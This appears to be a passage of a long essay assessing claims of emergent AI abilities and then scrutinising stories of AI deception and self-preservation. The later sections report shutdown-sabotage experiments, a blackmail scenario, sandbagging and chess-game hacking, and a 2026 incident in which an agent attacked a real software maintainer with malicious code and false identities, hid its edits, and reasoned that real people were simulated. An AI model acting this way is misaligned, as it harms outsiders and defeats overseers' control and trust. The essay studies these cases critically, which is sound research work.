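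Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, therefore tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero, on 500 competition questions and found that some of its answers already included self-checking. One answer included "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", and another suggested checking whether there was an error. The researchers counted an answer as self-checking only if it contained a phrase from a short list, such as "double-check", and a second language model agreed. Self-checking was more frequent in R1-Zero's answers than in the base model's, so training had increased it.

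DeepSeek has since given a likely source for the habit. An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the same paper, acknowledges that the base model's training data included a large amount of step-by-step reasoning, and that some of the web pages in it contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek writes that it included these answers unintentionally. The appendix also describes reinforcement learning as selecting and improving good solutions from those the base model can already produce, which is close to the sceptics' view.

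It is unclear how much the self-checking helped. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 answers from R1-Zero for each question and compared the answers with self-checking to those without. On nearly half of the questions, the self-checking answers were no more accurate. The model may check itself most when an attempt is already going badly, so this result does not show that checking is useless.

They also found a flaw in GRPO that could make answers longer without making them better. GRPO divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, so each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty of a token in a 100-token one. Among correct answers, the flaw favours shorter ones, but R1-Zero's correct answers also grew, from an average of 621 characters to 4,965, so the flaw can't be the whole explanation for the longer answers.

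Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training of many other models. Eighteen were trained by reward alone, from base models that hardly ever wrote the word. Their accuracy on a set of competition problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but 17 of them still almost never used "wait". One model's accuracy rose from 10.8 to 91.4 per cent, yet it used the word only 4 times in 2.4 million tokens. Its low starting score was partly due to the prompt format. After training on written-out reasoning, 13 of 14 models adopted the word.

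OLMo-3's developers released every stage of its training, so it is possible to see when the model began using the word "wait" often. It used the word 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after the first stage of pretraining and 4.03 times after the second, which included written-out reasoning. Reward training then raised the rate to about 12.7. R1-Zero probably developed the habit in the same way, since its base model also wrote "wait" before any reward training. The eighteenth model in Kou and colleagues' comparison is an exception. Its base model had used the word once in 434,190 tokens, but after reward training it wrote "wait" about 0.3 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly to correct itself.

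Sceptics are right to doubt the usual story of the aha moment, because reward training did not create self-checking. But accuracy did rise, and the other models show that such a rise does not depend on the word "wait". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the behaviours that result from such training as arising "spontaneously".

### Success within k attempts

The larger dispute is whether reward training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more often. The usual test is to let the model try each problem k times and count the problem as solved if any attempt is right. If a model has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

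1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has only two problems. The base model solves the first 10 per cent of the time and the second 2 per cent of the time. After reward training, it solves the first 90 per cent of the time and the second never. The average scores are:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 16 | 55% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model looks far better when each model gets one attempt, but when each gets many, the base model solves both problems and the trained model solves only one. Training has therefore made the model more reliable but narrower. If training had added an ability, the trained model would solve problems the base model could not, and it would stay ahead however many attempts both models got.

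In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues found that base models do catch up when k is large. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found the same with two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model on 120 AIME problems:

| Attempts per problem | 4 billion parameters, base | 4 billion, after reward training | 8 billion, base | 8 billion, after reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.8% | 28.3% |
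| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 38.6% | 50.1% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 50.2% | 57.4% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 68.3% | 66.8% |

This is good evidence that training mostly made existing solutions more frequent, but the test is weaker when models get many attempts. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 23 per cent chance of producing the right answer at least once in 256 attempts. Some of the base models' late successes may therefore be luck, or faulty reasoning that happened to end in the right number.

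Zhang and colleagues also looked for the token choices that training had changed. They had the 4-billion-parameter base model write each solution, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices for the next token differed. Replacing only about 4 per cent of tokens this way recovered 90.5 per cent of the improvement on single attempts. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35 per cent on its own.

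Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule cut the base model's score from 10.0 to 4.5 per cent, so the word helps only in the right places, if at all. The useful changes were few, and most were ordinary changes of wording, but they altered everything that followed, and solutions became nearly twice as long.

The mixture of the two models also solved 67.5 per cent of problems within 256 attempts, against 61.4 per cent for the trained model alone. So the trained model's choices also helped with problems it could not solve by itself. The mixture's lead over the base model was about the same size but could be due to chance.

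Some researchers report that longer or different training does add abilities. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, including logic puzzles. Their 2025 paper, *ProRL*, describes tasks that the trained model solved but the starting model failed, no matter how many attempts it had. To make their test easier to control, Lifan Yuan and colleagues invented functions that rearrange strings of letters. Their model first learned the functions one at a time, then earned rewards for applying two in a row. Afterwards it could apply more functions in a row than it had in its reward training.

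These results are compatible with Yue's. A method that only reinforces successful attempts can still produce a new ability in stages. Once a model can reliably complete two steps, it will sometimes complete three, and training can then reinforce that. Short training on competition problems, which resemble much of the text on the internet, may give a model little opportunity to develop new abilities this way.

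### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe or want, including when they are wrong. In February 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski published *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. He had tested models on the kind of stories psychologists use with children. In one, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside, reads the label, and the model has to work out what she thinks is in it. The latest version of GPT-3 solved 93 per cent of such tasks, about as many as nine-year-olds do, while models from before 2022 solved almost none.

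Kosinski used newly written stories, so the model could not have memorised the exact answers. But psychologists have written about this type of story for decades, and a model could have learned from their work that the character in a story about a misleading label believes the label.

Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, tested this later that month in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. In one version, he made the bag transparent. In others, Sam could not read, or had filled the bag with popcorn herself. The same model still answered that she thought it contained chocolate. As with the upturned trap tube, Ullman kept the task's familiar appearance but removed the reason for the usual answer.

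Ullman used only a few stories, and a model might fail them for a different reason, such as not connecting "transparent" with being able to see inside. Still, the failures are strong evidence that the 93 per cent score overstated what the model could do.

Kosinski published a much stricter version of his test in 2024. Each task had eight forms, including some in which the character could see into the container or somebody had told her the truth, and a model had to get all eight right. The GPT-3 model's score fell to 20 per cent. GPT-4 scored 75 per cent, about the level of six-year-olds. A model that always answered with the false belief would have scored zero, so GPT-4's answers depended at least partly on what the character could know.

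Even so, newer models did not always apply this knowledge. In a 2024 test called SimpleToM, Yuling Gu and colleagues described a shopper carrying a closed can of crisps to the till, unaware that the crisps were mouldy. GPT-4o reliably answered that the shopper did not know about the mould. But when the researchers asked what characters in such stories would do next, it was right only about half the time. Its score rose to 93.5 per cent only when they both reminded it of its first answer and told it to think step by step about what the characters knew. Developers have since replaced all these models with much stronger ones, so the results are evidence about the 2023 claim, not about current models.

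"Spontaneously" was the weakest part of that claim. Novels, gossip and court reports often describe people acting on mistaken beliefs, so a model that predicts such text well has had many chances to learn about this behavior.

### In-context learning and memory

Sheng Lu and colleagues proposed a general explanation of this kind in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2023). They suggested that apparently emergent abilities come from in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. Most tests of emergent abilities supply such examples. Models trained on written instructions don't need them, but Lu and colleagues argue that following an instruction uses the same mechanism. To remove both kinds of help, they tested base models, which have had no instruction training, without giving them examples.

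In more than 1,000 experiments, nearly all the supposedly emergent abilities disappeared. Knowledge of grammar or remembered facts could explain the few that were left. Lu and colleagues concluded that larger models had become better at using examples and had more knowledge to apply, but had not developed a separate ability to reason.

This explains why many different abilities seem to appear together in larger models. But removing the examples from the prompt also removes information about what the task is. PaLM often replied in the wrong language when the prompt was unclear, although it could write Bengali. Some of Lu's base models may likewise have had an ability but failed to use it because the prompt didn't make the task clear.

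The explanation also depends on in-context learning, which itself needs explaining. Berti and colleagues describe it as generalising from a few examples to tasks and concepts on which a model has not directly trained. A model that can do this is doing more than recalling its training text. The models in the study had not been through the kind of reward training that produced R1-Zero, so the study's results don't show what such training can add.

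### Solutions that nobody had written

The best evidence that language models can produce something new comes from problems that no human had solved, because a model cannot have copied a solution that nobody had found. Solutions to little-known problems are weaker evidence, since somebody may have already published one in an obscure paper. But in 2026, AI models settled two problems that mathematicians had worked on for generations.

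The first concerns points on a flat surface. Seven points at the corners and centre of a regular hexagon with sides of length 1 form 12 pairs that are exactly 1 apart. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that as the number of points n grows, the largest possible number of such pairs grows hardly faster than n, so that it eventually stays below n^1.01 or any other power of n with an exponent above 1. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this, which means that for at least one such power, some arrangements with arbitrarily large n have more pairs. According to The Decoder's report, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

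The second is the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps made of polynomials. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks areas or volumes near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the original. For example, the map that takes (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and the map that takes (u, v) to (u − v², v) undoes it. By July 2026 somebody using Fable, a model from Anthropic, had found a counterexample in three dimensions, which also disproves the conjecture in all higher dimensions.

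Anyone can check a counterexample like this by calculating the determinant and then finding two different points that the map sends to the same place. The mathematician Terence Tao remarked in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. For example, three polynomials in three variables, with terms up to the seventh degree, have 360 coefficients. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁷² maps to try, far more than any computer could search. Fable must have narrowed the search enormously, whatever method it used.

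Together, these results show that language models can do more than repeat what people have already written. The models learned mathematical techniques from their training data, as human mathematicians learn them from books and teachers, but the results were new. The evidence of novelty is stronger than for AlphaGo's move 37, where players could dispute whether the move had precedents.

The results do not settle whether reward training adds abilities or only makes existing ones more frequent, but they make the distinction less important. Suppose a base model has a one-in-a-million chance of solving an open problem in a single attempt, and training raises this to one in a hundred. The chance of at least one success in 256 attempts then rises from 0.03 per cent to 92 per cent. When a solution is easy to check, one success is enough, so this increase matters in practice even if the base model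 already had the ability.

Two successes also don't show how often such models succeed, which depends on how many open problems people have tried them on without result. And they don't show that a model that solves a problem would detect when the same idea fails elsewhere, which KataGo failed to do with looped groups.

They also cannot rescue the older stories about PaLM, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and GPT-3, because those were different systems.

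## Whether stories of deceiving and self-preserving AI agents hold up

Some of the best-known stories about AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off did not happen as told, so we have to check what happened before asking what it shows. Other such stories describe real behaviour, but people disagree about what caused it. With AlphaGo's move 37 and PaLM's Bengali, everyone agrees on what happened and people argue only about what it shows.

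### The chatbots, the drone and the CAPTCHA

In the summer of 2017, news reports claimed that two Facebook chatbots had invented their own language, and some added that alarmed engineers had shut them down. *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), the paper behind the story, describes programs that learned to bargain in English from a collection of human negotiations. A program trained only to imitate those negotiations produces the wording that people would probably use. The researchers found that the programs bargained much better when training also rewarded them for achieving their own goals. But rewarding good deals does nothing to keep the wording in English when two programs bargain with each other. The researchers were aware of this problem, and their suggestions for future work included making the programs' wording more varied "without diverging from human language".

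The exchanges that news sites printed were mostly a few repeated English words. To show that this was a language, somebody would have had to change a phrase and find that the other program's offers changed in a consistent way. Without such a test, the drift from ordinary English shows only that the training had stopped rewarding it.

The evidence for the drone story is even weaker. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone killed its operator for forbidding a strike. After it was trained not to do that, it destroyed the tower that relayed the operator's orders. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton then said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment.

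A person imagined the drone's behaviour to illustrate how an AI can exploit a badly chosen score, so the story is not evidence that AI systems do this. The point can still be sound, and the CoastRunners boat really did exploit such a score.

The third story is partly accurate. OpenAI's March 2023 safety report on GPT-4 described how the model tried to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. It posed as a blind person to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from a Chimp* that retellings usually leave out a researcher's help. The researcher suggested TaskRabbit and used the site for the model, which could not browse the web. OpenAI has not published the prompts or the transcript, so outsiders can't check whether the researcher also hinted that a lie would help.

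Saying that GPT-4 "hired" someone therefore credits it with a plan and actions that a person supplied. The lie is the part of the story that holds up. It shows that the model could write a false excuse to suit the situation, but not that it would have set out to deceive anyone on its own.

### Resistance to being shut down

In 2025 Palisade Research gave AI models a series of maths problems. Partway through, it warned each model that asking for the next problem would shut the model down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on with the problems.

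Small Wars Journal (2025) described this as models "actively circumventing explicit instructions to cease operation". It reported that OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs, called this a sign of "a dangerous capacity for self-preservation", and mentioned *The Terminator*. But the figure is hard to interpret without knowing what instructions o3 was given. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports that o3 often sabotaged the shutdown in the basic version of the test, but only sometimes when the instructions told it in advance to comply. So the 79 runs probably come from the version that didn't tell the model to allow the shutdown.

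The Google DeepMind researchers built a similar test for the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to keep requesting tasks until none were left, then submit all its answers. On its third request, it learned that the next request would shut it down, so if it obeyed, it could never submit anything. The researchers changed the instructions and ran each version 1,000 times.

| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
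|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance that it must comply with a shutdown message | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes priority over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| Told this, and also that a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Asked to shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

The 7 per cent covers only the runs in which Gemini immediately requested the next task. The researchers counted any other action as a failure, and many of the failures were attempts to save its work or submit the answers early rather than to sabotage the shutdown. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so the two groups' percentages are not comparable.

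In the last three versions, o3 and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, also complied every time, in 500 runs each. A model with no failures in 1,000 runs could still resist occasionally. If it resisted 0.3 per cent of the time, there would be about a 5 per cent chance (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing no failures. But a strong drive to survive should have shown up when the model faced being wiped, or when it had finished its work and only its continued operation was at stake.

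The clearer instructions set the priority and also told the model to keep requesting tasks, because Gemini had sometimes stopped acting altogether, apparently as its way of accepting the shutdown. Since both changes were made at once, the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

Palisade's follow-up had more mixed results. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises the full study, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested 13 models. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the prompt told them to comply, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs when told to comply even if this interfered with its task. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when it was told to put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

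Ambiguous instructions explain the resistance of o3 and GPT-5 well, but they explain Grok 4's much less well, because an instruction to comply even at the expense of the task is hard to misread. The Google DeepMind researchers tested Palisade's clarified prompts and found them less effective than their own, but they did not test Grok 4. Thorstad notes that most of the 13 models provide little evidence of widespread resistance, and that a model that kept solving maths problems would have caused no harm.

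A commenter on the Google DeepMind post objected that the researchers' explanation missed the real concern. An agent can't finish a task if somebody switches it off, so theorists have long expected agents with almost any goal to resist shutdown. They call this instrumental convergence, because agents with different goals converge on the same means. The commenter thought the models had followed this reasoning and that a clear order had only outweighed it. Developers can forbid one harmful shortcut with such an order, but they can't list every harmful shortcut in advance. One of the researchers replied that the models had reasoned only about their immediate task, and that this was no longer evidence of a general tendency to preserve themselves.

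The two accounts hardly differ on what the models did. Neither includes a wish to survive for its own sake, which is what people took from the Terminator version of the story. Under both, a capable model may disable a safety control to finish a job, and the Google DeepMind researchers call this a legitimate concern about accidents.

In April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on a University of California study of "peer preservation", in which models acted to prevent the shutdown of other models. The researchers suggested that the cause might be imitation of human behaviour or "perhaps something resembling AI solidarity". Models did this more often when they had information that other models existed in the scenario. That is weak support for solidarity, because a model would need this information to protect another model for any reason. A better test would replace the second model with an ordinary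 program that the first model needs for its task, and check whether it protects the program just as often.

### The blackmail scenarios

When Anthropic released Claude 4 in 2025, it described an experiment in which the model had access to fictional emails. The model could work out from them that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

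Anthropic then ran such scenarios with other companies' models. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints part of its report, which found at least some willingness to blackmail or cause other harm in models from every major developer it tested. Anthropic attributed this to "deliberate strategic reasoning", not confusion or error, and said it knew of no such case outside experiments.

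Summerfield and colleagues object that the scenario was contrived. The experimenters acknowledge in their supplementary material that they ruled out other ways for the model to meet its goal and put it under strong pressure. The behavior may also seem menacing mostly because of the story around it. A model told to recommend one dessert might learn that another is better, and then sometimes recommend the first and sometimes the second. Nobody would worry about this, although the model is wavering between conflicting goals just as it does in a story about shutdown.

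The usual defence of such experiments is that they show that a behaviour is possible, not that it is likely. Researchers made this defence of an earlier test in which a model managing a fictional share portfolio acted on an insider tip and then hid this from its manager. They called the result an "existence proof" and declined to estimate how often it would happen in practice. Similarly, engineers deliberately crash a car into a wall to learn what happens to the passengers, and nobody uses the result to estimate how often people crash.

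On those terms, the blackmail result holds up, because a model combined two facts from a set of emails into a threat without being told to threaten anyone. Calling this "deliberate strategic reasoning" is a stronger claim. It relies on the reasoning the model wrote out before acting, and researchers disagree about how closely such text reflects the computation that produces the action.

Another objection is that the models may have recognised the story as fiction and played along. The emails alone cannot show whether they did, because the supervisor really was fictional.

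### The comparison with ape-language research

In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching American Sign Language to a young chimpanzee called Washoe, who used 132 signs within a few years. Most famously, Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. This may have been a newly invented name for the swan, or two separate signs for the water and the bird. Summerfield and colleagues complain that the researchers collected such moments without working out how often they would occur by chance.

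The psychologist Herbert Terrace was optimistic when he began his own project in the 1970s with a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He recorded every exchange between Nim and the trainers, and later found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see, much as questioners had with Clever Hans. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs, nearly all of them repeated requests for an orange. After Terrace published his results, funders withdrew from the field.

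According to Summerfield and colleagues, research on AI scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that people did not intend, was repeating these mistakes. It relied on striking transcripts and often had no control condition. In one well-known study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, models gave more wrong answers after the researchers told them to, so they may simply have been following instructions. Another study reported that models hacked a chess game they were losing. Summerfield and colleagues accept that o3 did so, because it tried to rewrite the position of the pieces in 74 per cent of games. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacking, and these might just have been bad moves.

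They also object to words such as "pretending", which one paper used 137 times. They compare a model to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster tells us little about how the actor behaves in real life.

The comparison with the ape studies is most persuasive as a criticism of methods. Summerfield and colleagues do not conclude that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models. They give reasons to expect it, such as the many human schemes described in training data. Unlike Terrace, AI researchers can repeat an exchange with one sentence changed, as the Google DeepMind group did with shutdown resistance, working from transcripts Palisade released.

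The actor analogy is less reassuring once a model can act outside the conversation. Unlike an actor with a fake gun, an agent that sends a threatening message to a real address has made a real threat, even if it was playing a part. Summerfield and his co-authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where a year later an agent treated real people as characters in an exercise.

### What happened in July 2026

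UK AISI was measuring how well AI agents could break into a simulated computer network and find a hidden piece of data. To see the full extent of the agents' abilities, it had left them connected to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous uses. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the test machines. They stopped all the runs within an hour, according to its *Incident Report*.

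The most serious actions came from an agent running Claude Mythos 5, a model Anthropic offered only by invitation, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that the agents caused any harm.

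This story changed less when retold than the earlier ones did. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the models had taken 19 actions against third parties. The number is correct, but most of the actions were part of one continuous effort by a single agent. The 19 actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and the other used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reported that Anthropic considered the behaviour severe. The headline could suggest that harm had occurred, whereas the model had ignored evidence that it might.

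UK AISI accepted part of the blame because nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and a mistake in the instructions for some runs implied that the puzzle had no legitimate solution. But agents also attacked outsiders in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the puzzle legitimately. In August, the institute could not yet tell whether the agent had been treating its targets as fictional.

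### What the replays changed

A long task produces more text than a model can process at once, so the software periodically replaces the record of the model's work with a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident by editing the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and letting the model continue from there. Another program supplied realistic responses to the model's actions, so nothing reached the internet.

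The original summary called the people behind the project "personas", and the researchers corrected this in every version. They then added as many as 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer was outside the scope of the exercise, that the attack would affect real people, and that it would not lead to the hidden data. They ran each version 25 times. Separately, they asked the model directly whether an attack would cause harm and whether it was within scope.

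With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, where "continuing" means preparing or carrying out a further attack.

As in the shutdown experiments, an explicit order made a large difference. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in 3 of 25 runs. But ambiguity is a weaker explanation here, because the model could state the scope correctly when asked. The edited summary still contained a plan that listed the malicious code among the next steps, though, so the model was given conflicting text. People would also normally put such limits in the opening instructions, where a model might follow them more reliably.

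Mythos 5 was the worst case but not the only one. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The exception, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, did not attack. The result depends partly on the question, because when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

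The replays also show how the model justified itself. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. Another was that the dates were in 2026 and so must be fake. All the clearly invalid arguments supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than any other model in the comparison.

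Mythos 5 also described the maintainer as simulated more often as an attack progressed. To check whether it was picking up new clues that its surroundings were artificial, the researchers had another model assess what it had seen in 25 of these runs. That model judged that the new evidence counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, was neutral in six and supported a link in one.

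Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", a term from human psychology. The replays support the plainer claim that the model's written reasoning leans towards conclusions that let it continue the task. The researchers suspect that training rewarded this habit because it helps models finish tasks, but they had no access to the training data or methods and call their evidence indirect.

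In four separate incidents that Anthropic investigated, the model's behavior was easier to excuse because it had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had connected the system to the internet by mistake. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 was not told that the maintainer was simulated, and the summary explicitly stated the opposite.

This weakens the reassuring interpretation of the blackmail scenarios. A model that describes its surroundings as fictional may be right, as it was with the emails, but Mythos 5 described a real person as fictional and continued what it was doing. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to take harmful behaviour seriously even when a model writes that it is in a simulation.

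### Whether other models would do the same

Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out how far the behaviour extended beyond one incident. Each began with a summary of failed attempts, which put some pressure on the model to try something else. The researchers counted the runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | What else the researchers found |
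|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Considered that it might be in a test of its alignment in only 2% of runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Ran out of space for text in 153 of 200 runs, so the rate may be too low |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Stated in 24% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Usually held back because an attack would be harmful or out of scope |
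| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Usually held back because of practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 |

Alignment here means that a model reliably acts as people intend and respects the limits they set, following the definition in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

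These figures show that the attack was not a fluke, but they don't measure how often it would happen in ordinary work. Other searches and tests found much less. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged for signs of internet access, and found nothing as serious as the four incidents it already knew about. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed cases.

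The two scores of zero in the table mean different things. GPT-5.5 usually held back because an attack looked too difficult, so it might attack if it were more capable or the target were easier. Opus 5.5 may be better behaved than Mythos 5, or it may only be better at recognising a test. The researchers could not tell which, and finding out would require a test that the model doesn't recognise.

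## How the stories shaped what the field believed

Writers have credited these stories with large effects, including Google's purchase of DeepMind and China's national plan for AI. These claims usually combine a result, such as a high score or a victory, with the story of how the system achieved it, but the result alone might have had the same effect. The dates also matter, because a story can't have caused an earlier decision.

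### Breakout and the sale of DeepMind

News of the purchase came out in January 2014. Payne (2014), in *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind*, cited a report by the news site Re/code that Google was paying $400 million, largely for talent, and that its chief executive, Larry Page, had led the deal himself. According to Fortune's *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race* (2014), DeepMind had worked on simulations, e-commerce and video games but had not disclosed the details.

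Google was probably interested in DeepMind before the company showed its program playing Breakout at a research conference, although a common account is that the Atari work led to the sale. The demonstration came only in December 2013, according to millicosm's *Book Review*, which discusses a biography of Hassabis, and a deal of this size usually takes more than a few weeks to negotiate. The review also says Hassabis realised he would have to sell because salaries in the field were rising fast and DeepMind's investors would not supply enough money.

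Google may have seen the Atari program privately before then, but a program that learned seven games from the screen would have impressed a buyer even without the tunnel. DeepMind's paper from that December doesn't mention the tunnel, and there is no good evidence that the tunnel helped sell the company.

The tunnel had a clearer effect on audiences. Hassabis showed it at a technology conference in 2014, and a smartphone recording ended up on YouTube. In Scientific American's *AI Software Teaches Itself Video Games*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch wrote that the experts in the room applauded spontaneously, which is rare at scientific conferences. He then wondered whether such algorithms would be "our final invention".

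The 2015 *Nature* paper allows a rough comparison between the program's score in Breakout, which came with a story, and its scores in other games. It reported the program's lead over random play as a percentage of a human tester's lead. The figure was 1,327 per cent for Breakout, 1,707 per cent for Boxing and 2,539 per cent for Video Pinball. Few people outside the field have heard of the Video Pinball result, although it was nearly twice as good as the Breakout result by this measure.

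The scores probably influenced researchers more than the story did. Marc Bellemare and colleagues had already released free software for testing programs on Atari games, and DeepMind's paper gave other groups a score to beat on each of 49 games. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human benchmark on all 57 games in what was by then the standard set. A program could rank highly without digging a tunnel, so Atari would very likely have become a standard test anyway.

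### AlphaGo and China's "Sputnik moment"

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Many accounts trace the plan to AlphaGo's victories, which they call China's "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957.

The best evidence for this comes from a New York Times report, which Gotchamobi reposted as *Beijing Wants A.I. to Be Made in China by 2030*. In it, two professors who had advised the government on AI said that Lee Sedol's defeat had a profound impact on Chinese politicians. Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI* repeated their account and noted that the newspaper had not named them. The professors were in a position to know, but the impressions of two anonymous advisers are weak evidence of why a government acted.

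Later versions are more dramatic. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, writes that China's effort began with President Xi Jinping's personal reaction to the defeat of the world's Go champion, citing the book *AI Superpowers* by the investor Kai-Fu Lee. An extract from the book, published by TVO, makes the more modest claim that people in Zhongguancun, the Beijing technology district where Lee had an office, took AlphaGo's victories as "both a challenge and an inspiration".

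The accounts also disagree about which match caused the shock. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* names the March 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Kai-Fu Lee describes the mood during the May 2017 match in which AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world. The South China Morning Post's *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory* relies on timing, noting that the plan came two months after the Ke Jie match and adding, "Coincidence? Perhaps".

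Work on China's AI plan can hardly have started after Ke Jie lost, because experts from across the bureaucracy drafted it, according to DigiChina's *AI Policy and China*, and two months is too short for that. MIT Technology Review's *China’s Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country’s AI Future* reported from the event that AI had already been added to the national science strategy earlier that year, and that the government had pledged about $15 billion for the industry by 2018. Live video of the match was also blocked in China at the last minute, which would be odd if officials wanted to use the match to rally the public.

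The 2016 match fits the dates better. Jeffrey Ding, a researcher on Chinese AI then at Oxford, called it a "watershed moment" because it was broadcast all over China, according to Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race*. But the State Council had already listed AI among the priorities of its "Internet Plus" programme in July 2015, eight months before the match in Seoul.

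Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the 2017 plan to the government's wider economic strategy, which included a search for new sources of growth and the industrial policy Made in China 2025. DigiChina's translators offered several readings of the plan, including that it was a legacy of central planning, "not a moonshot", and that it was a bureaucratic manoeuvre by the people who wrote it. AlphaGo's match probably still made AI seem more urgent to officials who already meant to support it. That effect would not have depended on move 37, because it was the foreign program's victory that alarmed people.

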